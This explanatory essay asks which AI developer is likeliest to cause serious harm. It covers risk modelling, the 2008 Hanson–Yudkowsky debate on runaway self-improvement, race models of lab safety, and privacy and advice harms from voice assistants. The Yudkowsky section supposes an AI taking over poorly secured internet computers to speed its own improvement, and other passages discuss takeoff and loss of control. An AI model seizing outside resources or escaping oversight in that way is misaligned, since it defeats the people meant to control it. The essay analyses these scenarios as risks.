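# Which AI Developer Will Be the Source of Serious Harm: Existing Consumer Assistants, New Companies, and How to Forecast It

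## What the question means and the terms it uses

People who expect serious harm from artificial intelligence have long disagreed about which company it will come from. It could come from the company behind a phone assistant people already use, or from one most people have never heard of. In business history terms, the first is an incumbent, a large firm already established when a new technique appears, and the second is an entrant, here meaning a company founded later to build AI. The answer matters because regulators and safety researchers can watch only so many firms closely. People began naming likely culprits well before today's assistants existed, so it is possible to check how accurate their predictions were.

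"Danger" covers both realised harm and dangerous capability. Realised harm has already happened, such as deaths linked to chatbots or money lost to AI-written scams. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable mass harm but has not yet done so, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided. People worry about the restricted models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, mainly because of what they could do. A firm can have a record of realised harm without having a model with dangerous capabilities, or the reverse.

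"Come from" is harder to define, because the firm that sells an AI product often did not train the AI inside it.

### How a model becomes a product

A model is a trained neural network. An assistant is a product that ordinary people talk to, such as Siri or ChatGPT, and it runs on one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how developers usually turn raw data into a product. They first collect and filter the data. Then, in pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to reduce its mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which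 has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

Developers then train the model further for its intended use. They show it examples of the behaviour they want, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward may come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Finally, engineers build a system around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or replies. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that OpenAI built around GPT-5 and several other models.

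A developer can add safeguards at nearly every stage, by removing dangerous material from the data, training the model to refuse certain requests, screening conversations inside the product and monitoring use after release. Different companies may control different stages. For example, a shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model chooses the instructions and some of the filters, but can't undo what the model learned in pretraining. A flaw from pretraining can appear in every product built on the model, while a missing filter affects only one product.

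Siri shows how complicated the arrangement can get. Apple and Google announced in a joint statement, which Google (2026) posted in January, that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. But Craig Federighi, who leads Apple's Siri team, told reporters in June that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers, as Miller reported in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (2026). According to Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*, Apple trains the models and refines them with techniques from Gemini. In its June 2026 post on the new models, Apple calls them "custom-built in collaboration with Google", says it runs the most capable one on chips in Google's cloud, and describes the safety training and guardrail models as its own work. If the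 new Siri gave someone dangerous advice, these accounts would not be enough to tell which company's work was at fault.

"Developer" should therefore refer narrowly to the organisation that trains a model, not one that only sells a product built on it. Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for anyone who designs, builds or adapts a model or system. That definition would make every shop with a customised chatbot a candidate, and the question would be almost useless. Even the narrow meaning does not give Siri a single clear developer.

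### Training compute and the frontier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, the total is about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Few organisations can afford this much compute. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out most little-known companies as developers of such systems from scratch.

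But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 improvements came increasingly from further training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before answering. Two models pretrained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ considerably in capability.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, so a forecast based on a ranking of public products may leave out the models that matter most.

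### Kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means that a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, such as to commit fraud, manipulate people, carry out cyberattacks, or get help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from false or misleading advice to loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain control. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include lost jobs and people's growing dependence on AI for their own decisions.

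Only some of these harms fit a question about which developer is to blame. A cyberattack or a piece of lethal advice usually comes from a particular model, whereas systemic risks mostly do not. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that systemic harms can build up without any single AI system behaving badly. In that case, naming one company misidentifies the kind of harm, however good the forecast is.

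### Four ways a developer can matter

Two people can disagree about which developer matters most while agreeing on every fact, because they mean different things by "matters".

The "source" of serious harm may mean the developer that reaches a dangerous capability first. Being first matters because the rest of the world has had no time to prepare. It is less clear who decides when a developer has reached such a capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that leading companies have set for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes what a model can do, such as find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on results, and a model crosses it by helping with major attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's policy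 of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The paper notes that the same model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", without crossing Google DeepMind's. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about when a developer reached a dangerous capability, or about which developer reached it first.

Others may mean the developer whose system the most people use, which is OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in December 2026. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, gives about a billion monthly users each for Google's Gemini app and Meta AI, and rightly warns against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude had 56 million monthly users and xAI's Grok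 had 50 million, compared with more than a billion for ChatGPT, according to Qazinform's *ChatGPT tops 1 billion monthly users in record time*. App counts also miss people who use a model through another firm's product. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

Weak safeguards can matter more than popularity. A moderately capable model that helps anyone with anything may do more damage than a stronger one that refuses harmful requests. Grey and Segerie reproduce company grades from the summer 2025 AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. For readiness to manage extreme risks from future systems, Anthropic got a D and Google DeepMind a D minus, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F. The index separately grades protection against current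 harms, such as resistance to attack and the handling of user data. These grades are more than a year old and should not be used to judge the companies today, but separate grades are sensible because a firm that guards well against one sort of harm may neglect the other.

A developer could also be the source of harm because others copy its work, even if its own product is well guarded and not very popular. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one, lets other firms acquire part of that model's ability cheaply. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to learn from. It does shorten the lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Copying is even easier with an open-weight model,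 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring.

### Putting the pieces into one sum

Risk analysts in other industries usually multiply. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the product of how often a dangerous sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. They stress that a capability is only the source of a risk and does not measure it. Adapted to a single developer's system over one year, and with rare catastrophes kept in a term of their own, the sum looks like this:

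$$E = (N \times p \times s) + (q \times S)$$

*N* is the number of uses, *p* is the chance that one use leads to harm, and *s* is the severity of that harm. *q* is the chance that the system contributes to a catastrophe during the year, and *S* is the severity of the catastrophe.

For misuse, *N* is better read as the number of attempted attacks, which Murray and colleagues split into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time raised total risk in seven of them. The rise had several causes, because AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions, and the inputs to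 such models are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

The chance of harm per use is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that harmful answers can be too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model gives a lethal answer once in 100 million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has about one chance in 10,000 of catching it, but at a billion requests a day, the model gives ten such answers daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures across up to a thousand times more requests than the developer has tested. That helps, but it is not enough in this example, where one day's use is 100,000 times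 larger than the test.

Catastrophes have their own term here, rather than being folded into an average severity, partly because they need not scale with use. A single capable attacker, or a system that never leaves the company, may be enough to cause one. Some catastrophes also leave no chance to learn from them. Grey and Segerie make this point about existential catastrophes, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Aviation already does something similar. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer must meet that limit even if its aircraft cause few minor injuries.

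Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely. Anterola and colleagues quote the one in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, which is more than ten million times the laws' threshold of 50 people.

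In this example, which uses invented numbers, one developer sells a mass-market assistant and another runs a more capable system that only selected organisations may use. Harm means the number of people seriously hurt, and a catastrophe seriously hurts a million people.

| | Mass-market assistant | Restricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
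| People hurt each time | 1 | 1 |
| **Everyday harm per year** | **1,000** | **1** |
| Chance of catastrophe per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| People hurt in a catastrophe | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Catastrophic harm per year, on average** | **1** | **1,000** |

The restricted system is ten times as risky per use, yet it causes a thousandth as much everyday harm and more expected catastrophic harm. Both totals come to 1,001 only because of the numbers chosen, and a small change in one guess breaks the tie. The restricted system's total rises to 10,001 if its yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, and falls to 101 if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

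It would take a long time to learn which guess was right. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 99%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 99.9%. Over ten years without a catastrophe, the assistant would have hurt about 10,000 people and the restricted system about ten, so anyone who counted incidents would conclude that the restricted system was safer.

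The system's place in the ranking also depends on who may use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected misuse harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model open to the public through its developer's servers. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights. If restriction cuts exposure to a tenth, opening the system in the example to everyone would raise its average catastrophic harm from 1,000 people a year to 10,000 without changing the model.

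## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and later models of an AI race

Singling out one developer as the likely source of a catastrophe makes sense only if one developer can get well ahead of the rest. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued for weeks on a blog about whether that could happen. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that hoped to build a self-improving AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI published the posts and a transcript of a live 2011 debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it far surpasses everything else.

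Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would speed up economic growth enormously. They disagreed about whether the speedup would happen inside one project or across a whole industry.

### Yudkowsky's runaway project

Yudkowsky's argument begins with compounding. If people improve an AI at a steady rate *m*, its capability after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the AI does the improving, its rate of progress is proportional to its current capability, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and capability grows exponentially, like a bond whose interest is reinvested. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that the real process is likely to be more extreme. Either each improvement yields too little to produce the next one and progress dies out, or progress keeps accelerating. A commenter objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast growth. That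 seems right, and Yudkowsky conceded in the post that no mathematics could predict the path in numbers.

A sudden gain in computing power could also set off the process. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and has planned improvements that would take it fifty years to carry out. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents more, gaining 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the work would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would also run on the added computing power.

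This would favour a single project only if rivals couldn't copy each gain, and Yudkowsky thought they mostly couldn't. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another. Two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would represent it in incompatible ways. Improvements to one system's code would be just as hard to sell for use in a system built on different code. The gains would therefore stay with the project that made them and compound there.

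### Hanson's leaky industry

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computer tools to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start on one of the century's most powerful technologies and a plan for compounding that lead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that the team failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

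Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern. New technologies start out in many incompatible forms, then settle on a standard one that lets firms borrow from one another. Hanson separated an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the mass of smaller things it has learned or inherited. If most progress comes from content that circulates among developers, the whole sector may grow very fast without any project pulling far ahead. Architecture would have to matter a great deal for one project to do so. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

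Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the others, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and quality that depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed leaks and shared standards, which narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. They disagreed mainly about how much each condition would matter once AI could improve AI.

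On Yudkowsky's view, the developer to watch could be a few programmers with no customers. Revenue and headcount would be poor guides, and an inspector would need to understand the research. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* expresses puzzlement at Yudkowsky's apparent belief that an organisation like MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. In 2011 Yudkowsky had said that governments' attempts to develop AI seemed to produce nothing, but that this might change.

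Hanson's view gives much less reason to look for one culprit. A regulator who accepted it would watch the standards and components that developers share, and would hold all of them liable. Hanson compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls, who should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they can pay for the harm their animals do. Yudkowsky objected that even if no AI outruns the others, all of them together might outrun humanity. Hanson replied that AIs would still need legal institutions to keep peace among themselves, and so would hesitate to attack people whom the same institutions protect. If he was wrong, a catastrophe could come from the industry as a whole.

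### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Some fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that evidence could by then settle, and put Hanson a little ahead. Hanson did better on sharing, because developers converged on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images alike. Readers disputed part of this score because two language models still could not readily merge what they had learned, and developers mostly retrained from scratch. Yudkowsky was badly wrong about how much computing power AI would need. He had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, but the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. That growth also counts against the view that a small team could get ahead with a brilliant idea. OpenAI started small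 and overtook larger firms, but it needed enormous amounts of compute to do so. Hanson did worse on what kind of AI would succeed. He favoured Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, and thought computer emulations of human brains slightly more likely to come first than AI that people program. Yudkowsky rejected Cyc and expected one system to handle many kinds of work, which fits today's models well.

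One commenter credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general AI, and Hanson with expecting large projects that spend heavily and sell their output to the world. That seems fair. Hanson's prediction has been more useful so far for choosing which developers to watch, because large, expensive projects are easy to find. The central claim is harder to judge because it concerns what happens after AI takes over most of the work of improving AI.

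Neither man persuaded the other. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge would not slow AI down. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because narrow tools had always been able to progress quickly without much content. The language models that followed learned from a large share of everything people have written, which looks closer to Hanson's view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded on 5 September 2019, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky acknowledged the role of compute but attributed it to researchers' limited understanding rather than to anything basic to computer science.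 By then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Lead time against takeoff time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the question more tractable in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whether a front-runner gets one depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A developer with a short lead can therefore be dangerous if the takeoff is even shorter.

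Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If the final stage takes one month, the leader finishes three months before its nearest rival begins it. If the stage takes 18 months, the rival is 14 months into it when the leader finishes.

The second case may be less safe than it sounds, because progress could speed up towards the end. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month takeoff from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that it takes about 15 months to make half the capability gain. A rival 14 months in is 78% of the way through the takeoff period but has made only about 41% of the gain. A four-month lead could therefore still be a large gap in ability, and the outcome would depend on what irreversible things the leader could do in that time.

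Forecasts of the takeoff's length vary too much to settle the matter. Gan cites published forecasts with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Others would also need to notice the AI in time to stop it. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. The right policy also depends on how long development takes. *Superintelligence 28* quotes Miles Brundage's comment, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog.

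### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a close race may make developers careless. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

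A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

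$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, every team is completely safe. With more rivals or more enmity, each team takes fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
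|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to stay in the race. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. If the two are nearly level, the winner takes almost no precautions. Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. Among five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving *e* cuts the chance from 60% to 20%.

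The results on the number of teams and what they know have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. At low enmity, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, though it is always safest if they know neither.

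A long lead could therefore give one developer control of the world, as in Bostrom's analysis, but in this model it also lets the leader be more careful. If the lead shrinks, domination becomes less of a concern and carelessness more of one. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out weaker developers whose products hurt people or who release a dangerous AI system after the leader has finished.

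### Three rival labs in a 2026 model

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared danger need not make everyone slow down. In its model, players keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting.

Gan reaches a less bleak result, finding that the danger of catastrophe does restrain developers once moving faster no longer helps them win a prize. In the baseline model, three identical labs each spend 5% of their compute on safety and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the potential gains of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. Even a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals gives only a 55% chance of the prize. By the same formula,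 a four-month lead gives about 40%, compared with 33% when all three labs are level.

A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff, by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set one pace for every lab, the threshold would be only 0.25%. Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Most of it arises because a lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, which adds nothing for the labs as a group.

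| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the contest so that the labs chose to spend half their compute on research. The model adds the comparison with the other rows, which is sensitive to the starting figures. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The table also assumes that extra labs add no danger unless they change the pace. If each lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow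 down as rivals join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which run from one lab to five.

In this model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward together. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This is the extreme case of Hanson's leaky industry, except that the leaks now make the race safer as well as more equal. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to conflict with the 2013 finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest, but the two models address different situations. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, while firms that are trying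 to hold each other to a pace need to see what the other is doing.

In the model, additional safety work reduces risk less than one might expect because labs respond by racing harder. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while research rises from 50% to 75%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

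Because Gan's labs are identical, the model cannot show which real company is the most dangerous. It does suggest that little would change if the public or a regulator persuaded only one company to stop racing. When one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

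## Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

In the 2010s, most people encountered AI through voice assistants on phones and home speakers. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa with its Echo speaker in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. These assistants had little in common with the self-improving AI that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. Anyone worried about dangerous AI still had obvious reasons to suspect them, since three very rich companies were putting microphones in people's homes and describing the software as intelligent.

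### How a 2010s assistant set a timer

Suppose someone says "Alexa, set a pasta timer for ten minutes." A small program on the speaker listens constantly for the wake word, "Alexa". When it detects a sound close enough to that word, the speaker starts recording and sends the audio to Amazon's servers.

There, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. In the classic design, it looks for the sequence of words *W* that best accounts for the audio *A*:

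$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first term is the probability of those sounds if the person said those words, and the second is how likely people are to say those words. "Ten minutes" and "tin minutes" sound nearly the same, but "ten minutes" scores higher because hardly anyone says "tin minutes".

A classifier then matches the text to one of a fixed list of intents, the kinds of request that programmers have prepared for. It might give "set a timer" a 96% chance, "set an alarm" 3% and everything else 1%. Another program picks out the details a timer needs, marking "ten minutes" as the duration, which becomes 600 seconds, and "pasta" as the label. If the user gives no duration, a rule triggers a stock question such as "For how long?" Code written specifically for timers then starts the countdown and inserts the duration into a ready-made reply, which a synthetic voice reads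 out.

Mistakes add up along the chain. If the recogniser, the classifier and the detail-filling program are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the assistant gets only about 86% of requests right.

The early steps relied on machine learning, but people had to write the actions and replies. Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri* describes the software as essentially a collection of if/then statements and mentions that Apple employed comedy writers for Siri's jokes. A badly misheard request could set the wrong timer or trigger some other action, but only one that someone had programmed.

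### Why more skills did not make a general assistant

Adam Cheyer, one of Siri's creators, gave Scientific American an example of the problem. Siri could answer "Where does my sister live?" and "What's the weather in Boston?", but not "What's the weather where my sister lives?", because nobody had written the code to connect the two. Siri and Microsoft's Cortana handled roughly 20 areas at the time, which make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In 2019 Amazon said that Alexa had more than 100,000 skills, which are add-ons written mostly by outside programmers. That many skills make about five billion pairs. Most of the pairs would be useless, but somebody would still have had to find the useful ones and connect them by hand.

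Cheyer and two other creators of Siri left Apple and founded Viv Labs to build software that would make such connections itself. Samsung bought Viv Labs in 2016, before Viv Labs had released its assistant to the public.

Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work in the 1980s helped lay the groundwork for these assistants, called them "so incredibly stupid" in an interview with Knight (2019), *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*. He doubted that machine learning would help, because it finds regularities in what people say without understanding any of it. He gave the example of someone packing with a robot's help who says a book won't fit in the red box "because it is too small". A person knows that "it" means the box, and that it would mean the book if the sentence ended in "too big". The grammar is the same in both cases, so the listener has to know something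 about boxes and books, and adding more timer and weather routines would not give an assistant that knowledge.

Katz was right about the assistants but wrong about what would replace them. Knight also asked about a new OpenAI language model that some people were calling dangerous. Katz found its output impressive but wasn't sure what anyone could learn from it. The model had been trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word, which made its text coherent over short stretches, but Katz thought real understanding would need something closer to a child's experience of the physical world. Larger models, trained on far more text, learned to handle sentences like the one about the red box. Within eight years, models of that kind were running both Alexa and Siri, so expert knowledge of the old assistants had been a poor guide to what the same products would become.

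Executives later conceded much of Katz's criticism. In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that that generation of assistants, including Cortana, had all been "dumb as a rock". In 2024 Apple promised a smarter Siri, then had to delay it because the underlying architecture wasn't good enough, according to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026). Craig Federighi gave interviewers much the same explanation in June 2025. According to press reports that summer, Apple had first tried to join the old command system, which handled requests such as timers, to a second system built on a language model.

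### What people expected, and the harm that followed

People expected much more of voice assistants than the technology could do. Scientific American introduced Viv by describing "supersmart AI" that would make decisions for its users, and asked what would happen to travel agents and florists. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a talking operating system becomes far more intelligent than its users and leaves them.

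In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that Siri, Google Now and Cortana were symptoms of an arms race in computing and would probably look minor beside what came later. This warning has held up well, and it didn't depend on Siri itself getting smarter. There was no mechanism behind the cruder fear that one of these assistants would grow into a superintelligence. Writing a timer routine didn't make the weather routine easier to write, so improvements didn't compound in the way Yudkowsky described.

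Most of the harm these assistants caused was to privacy. In May 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon's explanation follows the chain described above. The speaker mistook a word for "Alexa" and later talk for a request to send a message. It played the question "To whom?", and the software matched the background conversation to a name in the contact list. The speaker then played a request for confirmation, and the software interpreted another stray word as "right".

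Other recordings reached people the companies paid to check the software's accuracy. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from one such reviewer and found 153 made without anyone saying the wake words. The *Guardian* reported the same month that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple suspended the reviews and apologised. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, without admitting wrongdoing. Amazon agreed in May 2023 to pay $25 million after the US government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years and mishandling parents' requests to delete them.

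Bad advice caused fewer scandals, though its consequences could have been worse. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and the speaker read out one from the web that involved touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. The girl's mother was with her, nobody was hurt, and Amazon fixed the error.

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people ask Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant medical questions and then say what they would do. The participants chose an action in 168 of 394 attempts. The researchers judged that 49 of those actions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have been fatal. The study used scenarios in which mistakes are dangerous, so these proportions don't apply to everyday questions.

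A forecaster watching for superintelligence would have missed all of these harms, because they required very little machine intelligence. They came from microphones, from how the companies handled recordings, and from text that the software read aloud without checking.

### New engines under old names

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. According to Amazon, its language models can combine several calls to outside services, so a user can book a restaurant table and text the plan to a friend with one request. Cheyer said Siri couldn't make this kind of combination. A routing system sends each request to the model that suits it best, and the available models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

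The companies' relative contributions were disputed within days. NBC Miami carried a report that Claude had handled the more complex tasks in Amazon's launch demonstration. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* reports that Amazon called this false and said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations, including complex requests, in the previous four weeks. Both accounts could be partly true, because a share of all conversations doesn't show which model handled the hardest ones. Anthropic confirmed that Claude helps power Alexa+ and said the product benefits from Claude's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

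The list of developers has grown since then. Journal du Net's *Alexa+*, a French review from November 2026, reports that the new system entirely replaces the old rule-based engine and draws on more than 70 models. Nova handles most requests and Claude does some of the reasoning. In France, Amazon also uses models from the French developer Mistral to judge the quality of Alexa's French answers, and Mistral says its models help to control smart homes. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop* (2026) reported that Amazon declined to specify which applications, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether Alexa is one of them.

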